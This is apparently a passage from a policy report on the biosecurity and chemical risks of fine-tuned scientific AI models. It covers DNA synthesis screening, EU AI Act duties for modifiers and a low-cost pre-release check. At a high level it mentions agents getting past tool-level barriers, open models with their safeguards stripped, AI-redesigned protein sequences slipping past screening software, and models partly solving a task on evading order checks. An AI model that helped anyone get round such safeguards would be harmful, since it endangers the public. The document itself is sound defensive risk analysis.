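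Both practices make more sense when a group trains on its own unpublished records. Nobody else can retrieve those records or repeat the training, so excluding the hazardous ones keeps them from the public. Carter and Butchello similarly treat new experimental data as a reason to give a biological tool a higher risk level. A laboratory with such data has good reason to review them before training and to consider hosting the model instead of publishing its weights.

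### Why chemistry has no similar exclusion norm

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that people could misuse a model built for drug discovery. According to Chan and colleagues, it took only hours to repurpose the model to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules, including known and new ones. Chan and colleagues cite this result to argue that safeguards should consider a model's function and intended use as well as its subject.

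Urbina and colleagues designed the molecules on a computer but did not make them, and a prediction of toxicity does not establish that someone could produce a substance or use it as a weapon. Their model generated molecules and was not a chatbot trained on papers, so the study provides little evidence about whether training on chemistry literature makes a language model dangerous. It does show that a model can be hazardous without being trained for a hazardous purpose.

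Chemistry did not develop an exclusion norm comparable to the one for viral sequences. One likely reason is that drug developers need models to recognise toxic molecules so they can avoid them. Removing toxicity data from training would make a model worse at one of its main safety tasks. Excluding viral data also makes a model less useful to virus researchers, but a general protein model can still do most of its other work.

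Chemistry also lacks a convenient boundary for exclusion. Toxicity depends on dose and varies continuously across ordinary substances, including many medicines. Developers could easily filter out data on known chemical weapons, but this would not cover new molecules like those in the demonstration. Excluding everything related to toxicity would remove a large part of pharmacology.

Differences in potential harm may also have mattered. A virus can spread from person to person, whereas a chemical harms only those exposed to it. Biosecurity specialists have therefore concentrated on pandemics, and the Biosecurity Data Levels cover only pathogen data. In chemistry, governments have long relied on controlling dangerous substances and the materials used to make them. These are plausible but unproven explanations for why the norm did not develop.

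Access norms have extended further into chemistry than data exclusion has. Carter and Butchello include the design of small biological molecules among the eight types of tool in their framework. This category and protein engineering together make up nearly half of Epoch AI's database, so the framework covers a large and active part of the field. But it offers little guidance on a language model that explains chemistry papers, because it concerns tools trained on biological data to make predictions or designs.

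### Language models that operate biological tools

The distinction between language models and biological design models matters less when a language model can operate a design model. An agent based on a language model can choose a design tool, prepare the input, run the program and explain the result to the user. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, warns that such combinations may create risks that tests of each system alone would miss. These combinations could let less skilled people use existing tools, and could help experts do more advanced work.

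Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested this for RAND with agents based on seven open and closed language models. They first asked the agents to identify suitable tools for various tasks. Many scored about 80% when a question described what the tool had to do. All did worse when they had to work this out from a realistic research scenario.

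The researchers then had the agents run two biological tools, one of which was ESM3. Most of the agents succeeded at least some of the time, but few did so consistently. Failures often came from mistakes in handling data or working without human help. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can already manage many of the first steps in using such tools. They did not test whether the agents could complete a harmful design, and they call for more targeted tests of design ability.

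Closed frontier models often refused to take part or had their replies blocked by filters, particularly when a task involved viral proteins, so their results partly measured the providers' safeguards. NTI reports that company policies are also slowing public access to language models that use biological tools. Anthropic, for example, announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, but it does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model, according to Axios. Such restrictions depend on the company controlling the model, so they do not carry over to open-weight models.

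Tool developers cannot easily provide this protection instead. *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that barriers built into the tools were ineffective against today's agents. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents could, in some cases, weaken rules that rely mainly on restricting individual tools or datasets. It recommends safeguards across the system, including controls on the language model, logs of how it uses tools, and checks on DNA orders. Its member companies can monitor the models they host, but not open-weight models running on other people's computers.

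Excluding data from a biological tool's training still has some value when an agent operates the tool, because even perfect operation cannot draw out an ability the tool lacks. But the agent may be able to fill the gap with a different tool or published information. Evaluators therefore need to test the agent with the tools it could realistically use, since reassuring results from separate tests of the language model and the sequence model may not hold for the combination.

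It is unclear whether fine-tuning on scientific papers would make a language model a better operator. Lee and colleagues gave the agents progressively more biological detail in their instructions, to imitate more knowledgeable users. This helped on some tasks but did not reliably improve performance across models and tasks. The agents' mistakes in handling data also suggest that a lack of software skill often limited them more than a lack of biological knowledge. Training on papers would do little to correct those mistakes, and could make them worse if the model lost its ability to use tools, as ether0 did.

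However, including details in a prompt differs from training on a large collection of papers. A specialised model might be better at recognising which tool suits a research problem, which is where the general models did worse. Evaluators could test this by giving the base and fine-tuned models the same harmless design tasks, tools and papers.

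## Screening of DNA orders and chemical purchases as an existing defence

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a language model still needs materials to act on it. The harder those materials are to get, the less risk the advice adds, so an estimate of marginal risk depends partly on defences outside the model. Analysts who follow Kapoor and colleagues' six-step framework have to describe these defences before they judge a release. In biology the main defence is synthesis screening, in which suppliers of DNA and RNA check orders. Chemistry relies on older controls over listed substances, which may limit the risk a specialised model adds less dependably.

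### The same uplift under weak and strong screening

Let *q* be the chance that a person gets the materials for an attempt, and *s* the chance that the person then does everything else correctly. The chance of success is

*P* = *q* × *s*

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises *s* from 1% to 1.5% without changing *q*, and that people make 100 attempts in a decade.

| Screening | Chance of getting the materials (*q*) | Success per attempt without the model | Success per attempt with the model | Expected successes the model adds in a decade |
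|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 0.25 |
| Strong | 5% | 0.05% | 0.075% | 0.025 |

The model makes success 1.5 times as likely in both rows, but it adds ten times as much risk under weak screening. A laboratory uplift trial could not distinguish the two cases, because its organisers supply the materials. Such a trial measures the change in *s*, so an assessor has to get *q* from another source.

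Screening also limits the risk a model can add. Under strong screening, even a model that raised *s* to 100% could add no more than about five successes per 100 attempts. Five successes with a weapon that could start a pandemic would still be a catastrophe, so the proportional effect of screening is more useful than this limit. If *q* falls to a tenth of its value, so does the risk that any such model adds.

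### What a DNA supplier checks

A laboratory orders synthetic DNA by sending the supplier a sequence as text. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the screening process from a supplier's point of view. Software first compares the order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. They may still approve the order, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to request such material. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), screening is meant to block sales to people with no legitimate scientific use for a sequence.

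*Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, federal guidance from the US health department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), recommends that everyone who transfers material containing a sequence of concern keep a record of the transfer. It also recommends that makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, check sequences and verify customers. Records help investigators trace an order later, which may deter some people from placing one, but they do not stop orders from going through.

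These checks cost money, delay orders and sometimes lose a sale. While they were voluntary, companies that skipped them had lower costs. Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and wants Congress to replace it with enforceable rules.

Screening software also needs regular updates. The Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which some AI-redesigned protein sequences got past the software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared. An assessor who relies on a screening system therefore needs to know when it was last tested.

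### The American policy of November 2026

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the US government first issued screening guidance in 2010 as a voluntary best practice and revised it in 2023. In April 2024 the White House released a framework that made screening a condition of federal life-science funding. An executive order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement took 18 months.

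The White House issued that replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its requirements. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. The policy takes effect in phases and applies in full from October 2027.

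An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. NTI welcomes the plan for NIST to test suppliers and screeners itself, since the government previously relied on companies to vouch for themselves. But the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It encourages suppliers to apply the same checks to all orders but does not require them to.

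*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises, in Chinese, the views that several biosecurity specialists gave *Science* magazine on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the rules to make misuse harder but finds some of their key wording vague, and he hopes suppliers will extend the checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only within the United States. She regards screening as necessary but one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

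Endy also doubts that NIST will have enough money to do the required work in the short time available. This matters for *q* because supplier certification depends on NIST's standards and tests.

Congress could extend the duties to the whole market. NTI supports merging two bipartisan bills into one that covers every supplier, whoever the buyer is, and hopes it will become law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation. In a June 2026 open letter, researchers, technologists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening and record keeping (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

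In 2024 the UK published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would create legal duties across the EU, but the European Parliament and the member states must first agree on a text. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them. That is plausible for large exporters, but it gives less assurance about suppliers that sell only in their home market.

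### Why chemistry relies on lists

The main international safeguard in chemistry is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and binds nearly every state. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. To organise declarations and inspections, the convention also sorts certain chemicals and their precursors (the substances used to make them) into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 those with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 those that industry makes in large quantities. States declare relevant activities above set amounts, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check the declarations.

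The treaty binds states, which must control companies and individuals through their own laws. More than 40 governments coordinate export controls on precursors through an informal body called the Australia Group. Some national and regional rules also apply to ordinary shops. An EU regulation on explosives precursors, for example, restricts what the public can buy and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions.

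A DNA sequence largely determines what the product does, so screening software can flag an unfamiliar order that resembles a known hazard. An industrial chemical reveals much less about what its buyer will make, and nearly all buyers want it for something ordinary, so sellers have to judge by the quantity, the customer and the stated purpose. Chemical control lists name substances or families of substances, and a newly designed molecule outside those families is not covered until someone adds it. The Chemical Weapons Convention still forbids using such a molecule as a weapon, but this helps prosecutors more than it helps sellers screen orders.

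Sequence screening also starts from a catalogue of known hazards. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that static lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, which CSIS judged to be well beyond the AI systems of the time. Since then, according to Hindustan Times, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses, all of which infect bacteria, not people. Screening for dangerous functions as well as resemblance to known hazards would cope better with new designs, but it is harder to specify and verify.

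The OPCW published an assessment of AI and the Convention on 11 March 2026. According to the news site La Nouvelle Tribune, it found that AI could speed up some scientific work and transform chemical research while creating new security problems. That finding is too general to settle whether a particular model adds risk. The same article describes a report by Crimson Flare on open models whose safeguards have been removed. The report predicts that such models will make sensitive chemical and biological knowledge easier to reach, but does not establish that an inexperienced person could make a working weapon with AI alone. In the formula, the altered models may raise *s* somewhat, while *q* still depends on controls over materials and equipment.

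### RAND's nine measures

Screening is one of nine measures in the layered strategy that RAND (2026) published in August. The strategy covers only biological weapons, and its worst case is a pandemic at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. RAND argues that different actors call for different defences, so the table matches each group of measures with the actors it is best suited to counter.

| What the measures do | Number | Whom they suit best |
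|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Lone individuals with few resources |
| Screen orders and customers for biological materials | 1 | Lone individuals with few resources |
| Monitor AI use and share warning signs | 2 | Determined actors who can get round access limits |
| Provide early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | 3 | Well-funded groups and state programmes |

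The last group works by deterrence. A state that expects investigators to identify it, or expects a fast medical response to limit the harm, has less to gain from attacking. The case for monitoring is that signs of misuse may look harmless individually but form a pattern when companies and agencies combine them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* notes that combining them requires shared infrastructure that no single organisation can provide.

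Open weights weaken some of these layers more than others. Nobody can monitor a model that runs on its user's own computer. RAND's measures include safeguards built into the weights, but the lead author, Steph Guerra, thinks it is unclear whether developers will ever make them resistant to tampering. Checks on materials work the same way whichever model a person has used, so they matter more for an open-weight release than for a closed one.

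This also calls for caution, because the estimate for an open model then depends heavily on a single safeguard. RAND's central argument is that determined actors can get past any one safeguard, and it finds that several of the nine lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Guerra told Axios in August that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, so there may still be time to build the other safeguards, though RAND cautions that some will take years.

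### When screening limits what a model adds

The claim that screening caps the added risk of any language model assumes that the model does not change *q*. In a RAND podcast (2026), Guerra divides the risks of AI in biology into three kinds: helping people acquire weapons, helping them bypass biosecurity controls, and enabling new designs. The second would violate this assumption. If the hypothetical model also raised *q* from 5% to 10% under strong screening, it would add 0.1 expected successes per decade instead of 0.025, or four times as much. Two open-weight models earned partial credit on an ABC-Bench task about avoiding order checks, which is some reason to take this risk seriously. However, the task was a computer exercise, and suppliers can keep improving their software while a downloaded model stays the same.

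The claim also depends on everyone having to pass the check. An established laboratory or a state programme may already have what it needs. If this is true of 20% of attempts, moving from weak to strong screening reduces the model's added risk from 0.30 to 0.12 expected successes, a cut of 60% instead of 90%. Most of the remaining risk comes from people who don't have to pass screening, whom RAND would deter by other means.

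An assessor also cannot estimate *q* from the share of suppliers that screen, because suppliers differ in size and people with something to hide do not choose among them at random. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. Multiplying these targets gives 72%, but screening could catch a different share of dangerous orders. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who have long championed screening, set out the targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They acknowledge that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

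For a model fine-tuned on biology papers, the cap is a reasonable working assumption when the user is a novice who would need made-to-order DNA. Whether it holds depends on what the fine-tuning improves. If the derived model is better than its base at explaining a failed experiment, the gain is in *s*, and screening reduces its effect in full. Screening reduces the effect much less if the model is better at helping users get past suppliers' checks. An ordinary collection of papers seems more likely to produce the first kind of gain.

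DNA screening does not limit the risk from a model fine-tuned on chemistry papers, so an assessor who cites "synthesis screening" as a safeguard for such a release is relying on a defence that applies to biology. Chemical controls do limit the risk when a project needs a listed substance, and the treaty behind them is older than any DNA screening rule and binds far more countries. But expertise in chemistry may affect whether a project needs a listed substance. The assumption that the model does not change *q* is therefore weaker for chemistry than for biology, particularly if the model has become better at designing molecules, as ether0 did. If the model has only become better at summarising abstracts, the difference is probably negligible.

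### Defences that are announced but not yet in force

The new American policy will be only partly in force until October 2027. Ignoring it will overstate the long-term risk of a model released before then, but counting it in full will understate the risk in the meantime. The invented example shows the size of these errors. At ten attempts a year, the model adds 0.025 expected successes a year under weak screening and 0.0025 under strong screening. The totals below cover the first five years after release.

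| When strong screening begins | Expected successes the model adds in five years |
|---|---|
| On the day of release | 0.0125 |
| One year later | 0.035 |
| Never | 0.125 |

Treating the policy as already in force understates the added risk almost threefold even if the policy takes effect on schedule, and tenfold if it never does.

Screening requirements could realistically be delayed or reversed. The White House issued the November policy 15 months after its own deadline. A month earlier, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers were due to start screening by function on 13 October, although the government had not issued the guidance it had promised. An assessor who gave credit for the 2024 framework would have had to withdraw that credit a year later. The new policy is also an executive measure, so a future administration can revise it, and NIST's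 duties under it depend on funding. Enforcement is also uncertain, even for established rules. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) lists enforcing the existing protections on materials and equipment among its priorities.

The main estimate should therefore use the defences that operate on the day of release. A second estimate can assume that the announced policy arrives on time, and a third that it lapses. If a release looks acceptable in all three, the decision does not depend on the policy. If it looks acceptable only in the second, the developer is relying on a government timetable to justify an irreversible release. The developer could instead host the model until the policy takes effect and then publish the weights. Other scientists could use the hosted model in the meantime, though they would have to wait to run their own copy.

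## Who has to assess a fine-tuned model

When a small laboratory fine-tunes another developer's model and publishes the result, EU law almost never requires the laboratory to assess the risk of misuse. It usually doesn't require the base model's developer to do so either, for models of the size most scientists use. Voluntary proposals go further, but they mostly concern frontier models.

### The European one-third rule

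The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The Act states that models can be fine-tuned into new models, but it doesn't specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the Act associates with the most advanced models). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as the original model's training.

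For many language models, the guidelines estimate training computing as

*C* = 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens used in training, counting repeats. The table applies this to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
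| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Fine-tuning on scientific papers | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The fine-tuning reaches 0.2% of the threshold. The number of parameters cancels out, so a model with 8 billion parameters and the same numbers of tokens would give the same result. At 8,000 tokens per paper, a group would have to train on 625 million papers, or go through a million papers 625 times, to reach five trillion tokens. Low-rank adaptation takes less computing per token than full training, so a group using it would be even further below the threshold.

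A modifier who doesn't know the base model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations (about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>) if the base model has systemic-risk status, and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> (about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>) otherwise. In the 70-billion-parameter example, fine-tuning on about 79 billion tokens, or roughly ten million papers, would reach the lower threshold. A modifier who knows or can estimate the training compute in that example could use over 60 times as much text before becoming a provider.

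The fallback could matter for a project like ether0, the chemistry model, whose final training stage took about 37,000 processor-hours. If its processors ran at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples, that stage took about 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, twice the lower fallback. This is probably an overestimate, because much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into producing attempts, and for models without systemic-risk status the guidelines count only computing that directly contributes to changing the weights. Under the main rule, ether0 would cross the threshold only if its base had trained on fewer than about 1.4 trillion tokens. The Commission's examples include much smaller models trained on ten trillion or more.

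These figures could change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the computing threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In July 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10<sup>23</sup> operations as the indicative level for a general-purpose model.

### What a modifier would owe

Many scientific models fall outside the rule, however much computing it takes to train them, because the rule covers only general-purpose models. These must perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, so the guidelines exclude a model that only plays chess, even if it took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. ether0 shows the clearest gain in ability of the derived models, but the gain is narrow and its answers are similarly restricted, so it may not count as general-purpose and could fall outside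 the rule too.

The Act also defines supplying a model on the market as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A university that publishes weights purely for other researchers can argue that it falls outside this definition. The Commission seems sympathetic, since it dropped several research models by non-commercial groups from its reference examples as unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

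A modifier who does become a provider may still have no duty to test for misuse.

| Modification | Is the modifier a provider? | Duty to assess and reduce systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a third of the original computing | No | None |
| More than a third, on a base without systemic-risk status | Yes, for the modification only | None |
| More than a third, on a base with systemic-risk status | Yes, with the same status | Yes |

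In the middle row, the modifier has to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the new training data. A qualifying open-source release removes only the duty to document. The public summary would still help an assessor by showing roughly what the model was trained on, but nobody would have to measure what the model learned from it.

The Act presumes that a base model has systemic-risk status if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission can also designate models below that level. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example, at 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, at 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup>, are both below it. Unless the Commission designates them, neither their developers nor the people who fine-tune them have to assess biological or chemical misuse under these rules.

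Responsibility also depends on who does the fine-tuning. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, explains that later training by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle. Google's duties for Gemma would therefore extend to its medical version, MedGemma. A hospital that made the same modification would normally have no duties as a provider.

The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. The guidelines also don't affect other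 EU laws, including those on liability, so a laboratory without duties under the AI Act could still face a claim for damages.

American law offers no obvious substitute. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks, but a university group that fine-tunes a compact model is not a frontier developer in the ordinary sense.

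### Why the Commission counts computing

The Commission considers training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, but the most suitable one for now. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Benchmarks would measure abilities more directly, and the Commission may use them in future, but a small developer would then have to run them just to find out whether it had any duties.

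The threshold is relative to the original training so that it works for both large and small models. A fixed number of operations would cover a modest change to a very large model but not a thorough retraining of a small one. The Commission also expects a modification above the threshold to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* presents the small number as a benefit, because most developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork.

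These reasons are good for transparency and copyright, since the amount of computing broadly tracks the amount of new data, but they are weaker for dangerous abilities. A modifier can add a narrow skill with little computing, as long as the training suits the task. A small model can also be trained on a larger model's answers, and under the guidelines, the computing used to train the larger model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

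A base developer cannot foresee what a model will learn from unpublished records, however few operations the training takes. This is a problem for the argument that large modifications are the modifier's responsibility because the base developer couldn't foresee their effects. That argument presumably implies that the base developer can foresee the effects of smaller ones.

The guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the legal criterion is a significant change in the model, and the one-third figure only indicates when that has probably happened. The Commission could in principle decide that a modification that used little compute had significantly changed a model's capabilities. But the FAQ states the one-third rule without this qualification, and a laboratory that reads it will reasonably conclude that it doesn't have to do anything.

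### Re-testing, hosting sites and licences

Tse and colleagues propose that developers re-test the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, use of tools or form of release. Meta's rule requires a new report when a change materially increases a relevant capability, so a developer has to measure the effect before it knows whether it needs to measure more. The list from Tse and colleagues is easier to apply, but nearly every scientific fine-tune changes the training data, so a laboratory that adopted the list would have to re-test almost everything, including models that sort abstracts. The list is better used to trigger a short comparison than a full hazard assessment.

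Hosting sites are the only place where someone other than the maker handles most derived models. Tse and colleagues count checks on users and monitoring by such sites among the main controls left after a developer publishes weights. A site can require a description of the training data, put downloads behind an access request or remove a file, but it can't review every model closely. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025. Spending one hour on each would take about 100 people a full year. Hosts would have to rely on a short standard form and look closely only at models whose forms raise a concern.

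A host also needs to know where a model came from. Researchers have developed ways to infer which base model a fine-tuned model came from, and are working on a searchable map of public models. If a base model turned out to be more hazardous than its developer thought, a host could use these tools to find its derivatives and warn their maintainers. Tse and colleagues caution that a determined person can defeat such tracing, and that people often upload modified copies without the original restrictions on use.

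Licences, too, can be ignored. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. But a licence still has some influence on people who intend to comply, including nearly every university group. The developer of a base model could use the licence to ask anyone who publishes a derived model to report how it compares with the base.

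The Commission's guidelines allow an open-source licence to contain safety terms if they are proportionate to a significant risk and are based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. The publisher may also verify users. But a licence that limits a model to non-commercial research does not count as open source. If a university qualified as a provider and added such a clause out of caution, it would lose its exemption from the documentation requirements. A term aimed at a specific hazard would be legally safer and would exclude fewer legitimate users.

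### The base developer, the modifier or neither

One view is that the base developer should be responsible for every fine-tune it could reasonably foresee. It has the money and skill, it knows the original training data, and one good test can cover thousands of later models. Only the base developer can keep the weights private, because a modifier starts from a model that is already public. Tse and colleagues adopt part of this view by making full release conditional on acceptable risk from both the base model and modified versions.

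This would place little burden on academic groups at first, since they would have no tests to run. They could be worse off later if courts or regulators held base developers responsible for what others did with their weights. Some developers would then stop publishing weights or restrict fine-tuning, and scientists who need to run a model on their own machines would lose more than they had gained by not testing. Kapoor and colleagues' objection that open developers cannot see downstream use applies to this form of responsibility, but not to a duty to test foreseeable changes before release, which doesn't require monitoring users.

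Another argument for making the modifier responsible is that only the laboratory knows exactly what it trained on. It can compare its model with the base model before anyone else has a copy, and it decides whether to publish. The AI Act already contains a version of this principle, since it limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. A chemistry group could not reasonably be expected to explain everything its base model learned from the internet.

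Most laboratories nevertheless could not carry out a full assessment. They lack biosecurity specialists, cannot obtain some of the hazard tests and could not pay for a trial with human participants. If publication required a full assessment, large companies would still publish, but small groups would keep their models private or not make them at all, so others could not reproduce their results. The requirement would also push people towards the behaviour that is hardest to trace, such as sharing files informally without describing the data.

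The third view, which would burden academic science the least, is that neither party should have to do anything for models below some level of capability. A compact model that does everything worse than models already in circulation adds almost no risk, and checking thousands of them would take specialists' time away from the few that matter. *Beyond the Binary* points out that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others, and argues that they should not all count as one class of risk. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier.

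It is hard to know whether a model falls below the threshold for assessment. Compute and parameter counts are easy to check but don't reflect narrow skills, while a capability test can't exempt anyone until it has been run. An exemption also doesn't account for unpublished data or small gains that accumulate slowly.

The most defensible arrangement makes each party assess the risks it can observe. The base developer should test what happens when skilled people fine-tune its model on material that anyone can get. The modifier should assess the risks from data nobody else had and from skills it deliberately trained. Below the frontier, a modifier who finds no sign of either should be free to publish without further assessment. Small laboratories would still have to look for these signs, but that is far less work than a hazard assessment. The arrangement fails if the base developer has not done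 its testing. The base model then needs to be tested properly, and that should not be the job of a modifier such as a chemistry department.

### A check that a small laboratory could afford

The assessment should start before training, with a one-page profile of who might use the model and for what. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares such a profile to the plan that medical researchers register before a trial, which keeps them from changing the question after they see the results. The profile covers technical skill, money, time, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity and operational infrastructure.

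Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor: ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams and well-resourced groups. Using these categories can simplify the assessment. The last three could repeat a small fine-tune on published papers, so publishing the fine-tuned model mainly affects ordinary users. If the training data are private, publishing the model could affect all four.

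The laboratory would then record where the texts in its corpus came from, whether any were unpublished or subject to access limits, and whether the corpus contained scored tasks as well as prose. This takes little time for a group that has kept good records, and it gives a host or later user most of the information they would want.

After training, the laboratory would compare the derived model with its base on harmless questions from the laboratory's own field, giving both models access to the same papers. It would name one or two practical skills in advance and count only the results on those. If there were 400 questions on a skill and exactly one of the two models was right on 20% of them, a difference in accuracy of about 4.4 percentage points would be distinguishable from noise. The laboratory would also publish any change in the refusal rate.

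The assessment takes little computing. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. If a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters and its base model each answer 400 questions with and without the papers, using up to 10,000 tokens each time, the total is about 2.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, less than a thousandth of what it takes to fine-tune the model on a million papers. Writing the questions is more of a burden. At ten minutes each, 400 questions take about 67 hours to write, so laboratories in the same field should share a set and keep it out of their training data.

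Most models would pass and need nothing further. The table lists findings that would lead the laboratory to seek an outside opinion before publishing.

| Finding | Why it calls for outside review |
|---|---|
| The training data include unpublished or restricted records | The base developer could not have tested their effect |
| The derived model beats its base on a named practical skill, with the same papers available to both | Training has added something that the papers alone do not supply |
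| The derived model beats the best available open model on that skill | The release may help people who already have better general models |
| The laboratory plans to add tools, or to publish weights it has so far only hosted | The earlier comparison did not cover the new use |

The second finding will sometimes be a false alarm. At the usual 95% level, about one harmless model in 40 will appear to gain on a given skill by chance. That error rate is tolerable if the only consequence is a conversation with a specialist, but such a finding would be a poor reason to forbid publication. The check will also miss small gains, and it relies on the assumption that harmless skills rise and fall with the hazardous ones they resemble. The laboratory should leave testing that assumption to a reviewer with access to restricted tests.

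The reviewer might be a biosecurity specialist at another university or a government AI institute. Few laboratories will know whom to ask, so funders would do more good by paying for a shared review service than by adding a risk statement to every grant application. During the review, the laboratory can keep the model on its own server and give access to colleagues who need it. A reviewer who finds a problem could recommend leaving out part of the data, hosting the model permanently or publishing the method without the weights. The service would need a short deadline, because if reviews routinely took months, groups would have a strong incentive to avoid looking for findings that require a review.
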